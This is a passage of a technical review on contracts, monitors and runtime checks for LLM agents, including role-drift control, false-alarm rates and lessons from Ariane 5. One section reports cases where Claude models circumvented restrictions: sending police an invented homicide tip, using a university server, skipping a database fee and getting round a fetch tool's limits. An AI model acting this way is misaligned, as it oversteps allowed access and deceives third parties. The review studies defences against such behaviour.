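P(whenever soft compliance falls below 1 − δ, it returns to at least 1 − δ within k steps) ≥ p

Soft compliance is the share of soft rules that hold at a given step. Suppose a contract has six soft rules and the shop sets p = 0.99, δ = 0.10 and k = 3. Breaking one rule lowers soft compliance to 5/6, or 83%, which is below the 90% minimum set by δ. In 99% of sessions, the agent must recover within three steps every time soft compliance falls below that minimum.

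This measure is more lenient than it looks. With k = 3, an agent could repeat a pattern of three rude replies and one polite one indefinitely without breaching the contract. Testing it also takes many sessions. Thirty sessions without a hard breach show with 95% confidence only that p is at least about 0.90, and demonstrating 0.99 would take 299 clean sessions.

In the main experiment, seven models gave financial advice in six-turn conversations. Each model ran 30 sessions with the contract and 30 without. Experiments on longer sessions, adversarial prompts and reduced contracts brought the total to 1,980 sessions. Depending on the model, sessions with the contract averaged between 5.2 and 6.8 soft violations, which Bhardwaj says "uncontracted baselines miss entirely".

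The baseline had no detector running, so it could not catch violations. Bhardwaj argues that catching them is the value of a contract, and compares it to a test suite that reveals existing bugs. But if the violations already existed, checking the uncontracted sessions afterwards against the same rules should reveal them too. Bhardwaj did this and found between 0.00 and 0.30 violations per session. Either the agents behaved far worse with the rules in their prompts, or the evaluation treated the two kinds of session differently. Neither explanation supports the claim that the contract uncovered hidden violations.

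GPT-5.2 averaged 6.07 soft violations per session, with a soft compliance of 83.1%. Over six turns, this works out to six soft rules, with about one broken each turn. The count barely varied between sessions. This pattern could come from a single rule that nearly every reply broke. Similarly, one formatting rule accounted for most of Claude's breaches in the customer-service audits.

The experiments also do not establish that recovery helped. When a reply breaks a soft rule, the system is supposed to ask the model to rewrite it and then count only the new reply. Switching recovery off should therefore have increased the number of violations. Instead, the number stayed the same to two decimal places for all four models in that experiment, which would be very unlikely if the sessions were independent, as Bhardwaj says they were. A "reliability index" did fall by about 0.2 on a scale from 0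 to 1, but recovery is one of the components used to calculate it.

Compliance with hard rules rose from 84% to 88% for Mistral Large 3 and from 91% to 95% for Claude Opus 4.6, with no significant change for the other five models. The monitor logged hard violations but never tried to correct them, so the improvement probably came from putting the rules in the prompt.

When the prompts contained the contract's rules, the cloud provider's content filter blocked 40 to 60% of legitimate sessions, apparently because of terms such as "prohibited" and "session termination". Bhardwaj had to soften the wording and choose a less restrictive filter.

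### Role contracts in teams

These trials all involve agents that work alone. *ATC* (Maliha, Pramanik and Jha, 2026) tested role contracts in teams of ten and twelve agents, making it the most direct trial of such contracts. ATC, short for Agent Trajectory Control, inspects each message an agent proposes before any other agent can read it, and looks for signs that the agent has drifted out of its role.

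An encoder first converts the message and its context into a vector z, a list of numbers that represents what the message is doing. Each role has its own set of typical directions in this space, which Maliha and colleagues derive from a description of the role and sample messages. ATC then computes four signals:

- D_out is the squared length of the part of z that lies outside the role's own directions.
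- D_leak is the squared length of the part of z that lies along the directions of other roles.
- D_ling measures forbidden speech acts. A classifier estimates how far the message asserts, verifies, delegates and so on, and the signal adds up its confidence for the acts that the role may not perform.
- D_logic counts the prohibited behaviours that are present and the required behaviours that are missing.

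A weighted sum gives the drift score:

E = D_out + D_leak + 0.5 D_ling + 0.75 D_logic

In a pilot study, messages that had drifted averaged 0.57, 0.49, 0.36 and 0.31 on the four signals, for a score of 1.47, compared with 0.36 for messages that stayed in role. The first two signals had a correlation of 0.76, which suggests that agents leaving their own role usually take on another agent's.

To correct a message, ATC looks for a target vector z′ within the role's own directions that is close to the original but leaks little into other roles. It chooses the z′ that minimizes

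‖z′ − z‖² + 0.5 ‖Qz′‖²

where Qz′ is the part of z′ that lies along other roles' directions. A language model then rewrites the message to fit the role, and ATC scores the new version. In one case an executor, which carries out actions, wrote that it would update the shared memory to mark a request as approved. The rewritten message said that the memory-writer had to make the update and the verifier had to confirm the approval first.

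This loop has two weaknesses. Maliha and colleagues do not specify how a language model that only reads and writes text should aim for a target vector. ATC also scores the rewritten message, but the published algorithm releases it whatever its new score, so a bad rewrite still reaches the team.

The table compares ATC with the strongest of seven alternatives, a fixed workflow in which the agents speak in a set order. Both teams had twelve agents built on at least five model families. EntCollabBench simulates office work with permissions and approvals, MultiAgentBench covers general collaboration, and SWE-bench Verified consists of real software bugs.

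| Benchmark | Tasks completed | Messages judged in role | Drift score |
|---|---|---|---|
| EntCollabBench | 66.8% → 76.4% | 78.2% → 93.5% | 0.29 → 0.11 |
| MultiAgentBench | 61.5% → 71.1% | 76.1% → 92.8% | 0.31 → 0.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 36.4% → 44.2% | 74.0% → 91.2% | 0.33 → 0.15 |

The drift score is the least informative column, since ATC rewrites messages to reduce two of its four terms directly. It also seems to disagree with the judge. On EntCollabBench, a team with role prompts and no other control had an average drift score of 0.41. If its messages were like those in the pilot, only about 5% of them would have drifted, yet the judge found 33% out of role. (Maliha and colleagues caution against reading the benchmark scores in terms of the pilot's.)

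An automated judge with a fixed rubric decided whether messages were in role. Maliha and colleagues do not name the judge or report how often it agreed with people, though they acknowledge that it may be biased. Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ECMR*, did compare their automated judges with people and found agreement of 0.81 to 0.86. ECMR is a controller for teams of agents that answer medical, legal and financial questions, and it can bring a drifting agent back to its role. Removing the memory that tracks roles lowered accuracy by 4.8 points, which gives some independent support to the idea that keeping agents in role improves the team's answers.

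Task completion is the strongest evidence for ATC because the benchmarks define that measure. The gain on EntCollabBench was nearly 10 points, and it was larger when Maliha and colleagues deliberately caused confusion, for example by passing a correct result to an agent without the authority to act on it. The team with ATC completed 68% of these tasks, compared with 55% for the fixed workflow.

It is less clear that the role contracts caused the gain. ATC rewrites every message, which might improve a team's work even if the instructions said nothing about roles. The experiment has no comparison team that rewrites every message without role instructions. One of the tests that removed parts of ATC is also hard to explain. Without any rewriting, the team still completed 69.7% of tasks, compared with 59.2% for the team that had only role prompts, so something other than rewriting must have produced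 that difference.

The reported call and token counts are also inconsistent. The team with only role prompts made 12.4 model calls per task. ATC rewrites every message, which should roughly double that number, but its reported figure is 15.2. Each turn could produce at most 512 tokens, so 12.4 calls should generate no more than about 6,300 tokens, but the reported figure is 116,000. Either the call counts or the token counts must be mislabeled, which makes ATC's claim of low overhead difficult to assess.

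Rewriting only the worst messages may be a sensible compromise. When ATC rewrote only messages with a drift score above 0.5, about a quarter of them, it kept nearly half of the improvement in completed tasks. This also interferes less with agents whose duties legitimately overlap. In a test of 100 messages with such overlap, full ATC did harm in 5.6% of cases and a stricter setting in 18.4%.

ATC mostly detects agents that do another role's work. Suppose the refund team's verifier writes "I have checked the payment against the policy and it is correct" without having looked at either. The message sounds like a verifier, so the first two signals stay low, and confirming a payment is a speech act that a verifier may perform. Only the fourth signal could detect the missing check, and only if the contract requires a lookup and the program that extracts behaviours looks for one in the agent's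 history. The judge would not help, because the published definition gives it only the message and the role. ATC's 93.5% therefore measures whether agents sound like their roles, not whether they did the work their roles require.

A simpler measure of overstepping does not need an encoder. *A Trace-Based Assurance Framework for Agentic AI Orchestration* (Paduraru, Bouruc and Stefanescu, 2026) defines a role contract as a set of allowed actions and a list of obligations. Its drift score is the share of an agent's steps that fall outside the allowed actions. If the policy checker takes 20 steps and one of them is a payment, it scores 5%. Separate contracts cover the obligations, so a missing lookup would count as a breach even when the drift score is zero. This approach fits the refund team better than ATC does, but Paduraru and colleagues have not yet reported a trial of it.

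### How many alarms are real

Even a monitor that performs well in trials can produce mostly false alarms, because serious breaches are rare in ordinary work. Let b be the share of runs that contain a breach, r the share of those runs that the monitor catches, and f the share of clean runs that it wrongly flags. Then

share of alarms that are real = r × b / (r × b + f × (1 − b))

In its replay of SOPBench, ContrAgent wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of safe runs for 19 of 23 models and up to 4.5% for the other four. The table uses a realistic false-alarm rate of 1% and the 75% detection rate for 10,000 runs.

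| Runs with a breach | Breaches | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 200 | 150 | 50 | 98 | 60% |
| 0.2% | 20 | 15 | 5 | about 100 | 13% |

At the lower breach rate, there are about seven false alarms for every real one. Real and false alarms are equally common when about 1.3% of runs contain a breach. Reducing false alarms helps more than catching more breaches. At the lower breach rate, 17% of alarms would be real if the monitor caught every breach (r = 100%), compared with 43% if the false alarm rate f fell to 0.2%.

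Better agents make this problem worse. The recorded SOPBench runs included 417 unsafe runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and only 14 by GPT-5. A monitor whose alerts were worth reading for the older model could produce mostly false alarms for the newer one, even with the same rules and accuracy.

False alarms also add up across a team's monitors. If the refund team has four monitors and each wrongly flags 1% of clean runs, up to 4% of clean runs will raise at least one false alarm, or as many as 400 in 10,000.

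A monitor with fixed rules makes the same mistake whenever the same situation recurs. The 98 false alarms in the first row might come from two or three badly written rules, which the shop could find by grouping the alarms by rule and reading a few from each group. An LLM judge's mistakes may be harder to trace, because the judge can give different verdicts on the same run.

A false alarm wastes a few minutes of someone's time if the monitor only logs breaches, but if it blocks the action, a customer who deserves a refund may not get it or may have to wait for a person to review the case. The shop could reasonably block payments that exceed the approved amount, because the monitor is unlikely to be wrong about them and a mistake by the agent is expensive, and log breaches that can be reviewed later.

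## Experience with contracts and monitors in working systems

A system that detects a breach also needs a safe response to it. On the first Ariane 5 flight in 1996, the software correctly detected an error, but the response its specification required led to the loss of the rocket. The case started a dispute about whether a written contract would have prevented the error.

### Ariane 5 and an assumption that nobody rechecked

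Ariane 5 steered using an inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's orientation and movement. It carried two of these systems with identical hardware and software, one active and one ready to take over. The software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4. It included an alignment calculation that is useful only before lift-off. Ariane 4's engineers had let this calculation run for 50 seconds after the start of flight mode so that they could quickly restart an interrupted countdown, which they did once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different countdown and did not need this feature.

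Software in Ariane 5's two inertial reference units converted a floating-point number called the horizontal bias into a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed faster than Ariane 4, so the number grew too large and the conversion failed. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board (1996), in *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, found that both units stopped almost simultaneously, about 37 seconds into the flight sequence. The rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded.

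Engineers had foreseen that conversions like this one could fail. They identified seven variables at risk and protected four. They left the other three unprotected, partly to keep the computer's workload below 80% and partly because they believed these values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. That was true of the horizontal bias on Ariane 4. The companies involved then agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification, so the supplier had no new trajectory to check the old limit against. In role-contract terms, the unchanged component failed because its new environment violated one of its assumptions.

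The specification required a unit to report any such error, save a record of it and shut down its processor. Shutting down makes sense after a random hardware fault, because the second unit can take over. But a design error affects both units. Similarly, a policy checker and a verifier that run on the same model may miss the same bad request. The board suggested that the units could instead have kept sending their best estimates of the rocket's orientation.

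### Would a contract have saved the rocket?

Jézéquel and Meyer (1997), in *Design by Contract*, argue that it probably would have. Their contract is a precondition on the conversion routine:

horizontal_bias ≤ Maximum_bias

They give three ways this line could have helped. It might have triggered an alarm during testing. It could also have been active in flight, although they think the limits on computing time would probably have ruled that out. Most importantly, in their view, reviewers would have seen the condition in the code and checked it against every use of the routine, including the new one. Meyer had a commercial interest in the answer, since his company sold Eiffel, the language with built-in contracts.

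Garlington (1997), in *Critique of "Put it in the contract"*, finds no compelling evidence for any of the three. Engineers who thought the overflow practically impossible might never have written the precondition. Even if they had written it, the supplier's reviewers would not have had the trajectory, and the people who did had already agreed that it didn't matter. Assertions would not have helped in the full simulations either, because those used a software substitute for the real units.

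Garlington also points out errors in the proposed precondition. It takes an integer, but the failure occurred while the software was producing that integer, so the check would have come too late. It also sets no lower limit, so a large negative number would pass and could cause the same failure. Two specialists made these errors even though they wrote the contract after the accident and knew exactly what it had to catch. Jézéquel replied that the paper had been much less ambitious than Garlington made it sound.

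Garlington's argument about checking in flight is more convincing. The computer detected the failed conversion, and a second check that raised another exception would have led to the same shutdown. The inquiry partly supports Jézéquel and Meyer on documentation. The board wrote that a declaration of the unit's operating limits, which it thought should be mandatory for critical devices, would have revealed the mismatch with Ariane 5's trajectory. But that declaration could have been an ordinary document, and someone would still have had to compare it with the trajectory. The board also concluded that a ground test with simulated flight signals would have exposed the fault, and such a test would not have required a contract.

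### Contracts in ordinary code

*Contracts in Practice* (Estler, Furia and colleagues, 2014) examined 21 projects written in Eiffel, C# and Java that already used contracts. In most of them, more than a third of the program elements had some kind of contract, and that share stayed fairly stable over time. Programmers showed no strong preference for preconditions, postconditions or invariants. They changed the contracts much less often than the code, which suggests that contracts may be manageable to maintain. Because the study selected projects that already used contracts, it does not estimate how many developers write them.

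Two other studies linked assertions, which are simple checks inside a program, to fewer recorded faults. Kudrjavets, Nagappan and Ball (2006) found that in two Microsoft components, files with more assertions per line had fewer faults per line. Casalnuovo, Devanbu and colleagues (2015), in *Assert Use in GitHub Projects*, found fewer defects in C and C++ functions that contained assertions.

Neither result shows that assertions prevented faults. Casalnuovo and colleagues also found that developers who add assertions to a function tend to have done more of the work on it, and such developers may make fewer mistakes anyway. Programmers may also find it easier to write assertions for code that is already simple and well understood, which could explain part of the association. A randomized trial would separate these effects, but few companies would want to withhold checks from half their code.

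### A monitor with a simple fallback

The US Air Force began fitting F-16 fighters with an automatic ground-collision avoidance system in 2014. The system predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a digital terrain map. If a crash is imminent and the pilot hasn't reacted, it rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up and returns control to the pilot. In 2016 it recovered the aircraft of a student pilot who had lost consciousness in a hard turn.

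The monitor responds with the same simple manoeuvre every time and does not need to infer what the pilot was trying to do. Its designers ranked avoiding harm and not impeding the pilot above preventing collisions, so it does not intervene until almost the last moment. A pilot who flies low on purpose would soon switch off a system that kept interfering.

The refund team has an even simpler fallback, since it can hold the payment and pass the case to a person. Ariane 5 had no comparable fallback, and a faulty unit could safely stop only while the other unit still worked. A shop should also check what its fallback relies on, because holding 500 refunds is not a useful safeguard if one person has to review them all.

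### Claude's actions on real websites

Developers of AI agents have begun to publish their own agents' failures. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described cases in which Claude models took unintended actions on real websites. Anthropic attributes most of them to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it cannot complete a task as given. It says the cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it had reported earlier in the year.

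The table lists four of the cases, each with a duty that seems to have been breached and a rule on tool calls that might have covered it. Anthropic did not write these duties as contracts, so the last two columns are a reconstruction.

| What happened | Duty | Possible rule on tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 sent police an invented tip about a homicide | Do not give false information to the police | Submit no form without approval |
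| Claude Mythos Preview ran commands on a university's server | Use a service only as its owner offers it | Allow only listed operations on that server |
| Claude Mythos 5 queried a state agency's database without paying the fee | Pay or do without the data | No query before a recorded payment or authorization |
| Claude got around limits in its tool for fetching web pages | Stay within the tool's limits | Apply the limits to every call that has the same effect |

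The false homicide tip that Claude sent to Philadelphia police is the hardest case for contracts. Anthropic had asked Claude to generate and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic had told Claude not to log in, open an account, give out personal data, buy anything or make a destructive submission, but had not forbidden form submissions in general. Claude wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the website contained no description. It left the name and contact fields empty.

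A monitor that enforced the first four prohibitions perfectly would have let this tip through. The fifth might have stopped it if a judge had counted a false tip as "destructive," but that word more naturally suggests deleting data. The rule needed to block the tip was missing, and translating the existing rules better would not have supplied it. Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* that Claude models also filed visa forms during tests. A rule requiring approval for every form would cover both cases but would make an agent nearly useless for work that consists of filling in forms.

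The fee is much easier to turn into a contract. The rule has the same form as "no refund before approval":

(¬query U authorization) ∨ G ¬query

The monitor still needs the information that the database charges a fee, which the formula doesn't provide. This case occurred during an Anthropic researcher's statistics project. A check only for whether the data arrived would have counted the query as a success. Claude had a legitimate reason to contact the university's server because it needed a scientific tool there, so approving the server as a whole would not have been enough.

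A contract could also restrict persistence itself, for instance by requiring an agent to report to a person as its next action after any refusal. But a good research assistant that cannot open one public source looks for another, and this rule would prevent that too. A more practical version would let the agent try approved alternatives and require a report once those run out, though somebody would have to list the alternatives in advance.

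Anthropic found most of the cases by reviewing transcripts, which it began doing in July 2026. Claude sent the police tip on July 18, but the company did not discover it until September 28. Philadelphia's police called the delay "unacceptable". Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that Anthropic did not publish the number of incidents, the number of transcripts it reviewed or the share of runs affected. The cases therefore show what kinds of duty agents break but cannot be used to estimate how often they do so.

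Anthropic has since built tooling that, when tested, blocked every case the company had described. The tooling needed to pass this test, but the test was easy because the designers already knew the cases. The company also switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. This fallback is simple, but the tests no longer resemble ordinary work on the web.

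### Checks on tool calls in production

Some companies already check agents' tool calls before running them. An early example is Anthropic's tool for fetching web pages, which refuses addresses that Claude has made up. The programmer Willison (2025) considers this the most protective of the tool's restrictions, because attackers often try to make a model put private data into an address it invents. The rule is effectively a precondition on one tool. However, it accepts any address in the user's message, and Willison notes that many applications paste untrusted text into that message. An address in that text meets the precondition even though the assumption behind the rule, that the user supplied the address, is false.

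Other checks rely on a model's judgment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment or for unexpected internet access. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the call, ends the task and alerts a person. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call* that Google has released a preview of a similar service for its cloud customers, in which a judge model blocks tool calls that break a company's rules.

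The most detailed public figures come from a small firm, Workloft, which tested a gate on its own agents' calls. *Read the web, lose the shell* (Alfred and Bob, 2026) describes how the gate marks a session once the agent has read something from the open web, and from then on denies a short list of dangerous actions, such as uploading data to an unknown host. Like the monitors discussed earlier, the gate relies on a record of earlier steps, because each step in an attack can look harmless by itself. Its policy is a text file of permissions, prohibitions and obligations, and it makes decisions without a language model.

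Alfred and Bob replayed recorded and simulated calls without carrying them out:

| Test | Earlier checks | With the gate |
|---|---|---|
| 32 calls simulating an attack, blocked | 6 | 31 |
| 50 real calls after reading web content, wrongly blocked | 1 | 0 |
| 8,166 real calls from 66 sessions, would block | not reported | 80 |

The 80 blocks are more informative than the zero. The gate's rules applied to the roughly 72% of real calls that came after the agent had read untrusted content, and it would have stopped about 1.4% of those. At that rate, a random sample of 50 would contain no blocked call about half the time. If all 80 blocked calls were legitimate, the gate would have wrongly interrupted each session 1.2 times on average.

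These figures also show the effect of maintaining the rules, which is rarely reported. The first version would have blocked 1.76% of all real calls, or about 144. Tightening five rules cut that to 80 without letting through any more of the simulated attacks. Alfred and Bob acknowledge that they tuned the rules on the same transcripts they used for the test, so new work would probably produce more false blocks. The blocking decision itself takes a negligible 0.006 milliseconds.

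No independent body appears to have published how many calls systems with contracts and monitors block in production, how many of those blocks are mistakes, or how many hours a month people spend on the rules. The White House now requires AI companies to report security incidents, according to Slashdot's *Claude Sent Police a Fake Murder Tip* (2026). These reports may expose more failures, but a count of incidents doesn't measure how much legitimate work a monitor stopped. For now, benchmark trials are the better evidence on accuracy, though they provide little information about upkeep.

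### From fixed components to language-model roles

The most useful lesson from Ariane for agents is that anyone who reuses a component should have its assumptions in writing and check them against the new setting. Suppose the online shop moves its policy checker to a second shop that sells in yen. A refund limit of 100, meant as dollars, would block nearly every refund, and the staff would notice at once. If a checker moved from yen to dollars instead, a limit of 10,000 would allow almost any refund, and the staff might not notice for months.

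Other lessons depend on the component behaving the same way every time. Ariane's engineers could have calculated the largest horizontal bias from the trajectory and relied on the result, because converting the same number always gives the same outcome. Nobody can calculate from a customer's message whether a language model will read the policy, so the shop can only run the policy checker many times and estimate how often the model reads it.

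Runtime checks are therefore more useful for agents than they were for the Ariane rocket. They also add less relative overhead, because Ariane's computer had a strict workload limit, whereas a model call takes so long that checking a fixed rule adds almost nothing to it.

Contracts for agents will probably also need more maintenance than the stable contracts that Estler and colleagues found. A contract monitor such as ContrAgent identifies a refund by the name of the tool. If an engineer renames the tool without updating the monitor, the monitor no longer detects refunds and every run passes. Song reduces this risk by keeping tool names out of the contract. Separate files link each numbered rule to the current tools and tests, so a new name requires a change in only one place. An automatic test that deliberately breaks each rule after every update would catch a link that someone forgot to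 update, because the expected alarm would not appear.

Changes to prompts need the same care. Song gives the hypothetical example of a release that raises an agent's overall accuracy from 86% to 91% but performs 4% worse on a compliance boundary, such as not leaking personal data. A team that looked only at overall accuracy would approve this release. Song would instead test each scenario repeatedly and reject the release if the agent broke a safety rule even once.

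### Proof before every call

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) proposes a stronger arrangement, in which the agent must prove that a call respects the contract before the call can run. The agent works inside a sealed environment called the Airlock and can affect the world only through the contract's tools. For each call, the Airlock derives the statement to prove from the contract, a formal description of what the tool can do, and the information the agent can see. The agent writes a proof in the language Lean, and a small program checks it. If the proof fails, the call does not run and the agent receives an error message.

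Their example is a family whose agent hires a travel agency's agent to arrange three nights away and a visa. At every moment, the contract requires

spent ≤ 2000 ∧ disclosed ⊆ {consulate} ∧ every booked hotel has a recorded rating of at least 7

so the trip may cost at most €2,000 including fees, and the passport may go only to the consulate. The agency's agent first tries to book a hotel that pays it a commission. The hotel has no rating yet, so no valid proof exists. It then obtains a rating, which is 5, and asking again returns the same answer. An email later tells the agent to send the passport to another address, and the Airlock rejects that call as well. It does not need to detect the commission or recognize the email as an attack. Once the agent proves that the bookings are complete and the visa is granted, it receives a €300 payment that the Airlock has held from the start.

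This approach is more flexible than an ordinary monitor because the parties state only what must remain true, and the agent may choose any sequence of payments that it can prove stays within the budget. A weak agent that can't find a proof gets less done but does not become more dangerous. With a list of permitted calls, the person writing the list has to foresee every situation in which a permitted call could do harm.

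Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the clauses hold for any agent, even a malicious one, if the Airlock works and the tool descriptions are correct. The second condition resembles the one that failed on Ariane 5. If a booking service adds a fee that its formal description omits, the agent can give a valid proof and still exceed the budget. Someone has to update the description when the service changes, and Ciliberto and colleagues want a named party to be responsible for each such assumption.

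The proof also doesn't cover judgments of meaning. A language model with a fixed prompt rates the hotels from photos and reviews, and the contract takes the rating as correct. The agent can prove that the recorded rating is 8, but not that the hotel is good. Similarly, a refund verifier could prove that it opened every document and that a judge recorded "evidence sufficient", even if the judge had overlooked the repairer's report.

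The sealed environment might have prevented the false police tip more simply than the proofs. If the contract had included no tool for submitting forms, Claude could not have submitted the tip, even if nobody had thought to forbid it. That protection would be lost if a task required a general-purpose browser. The construction so far covers one agent under one contract, so a team would need a way to pass obligations from one role to the next.
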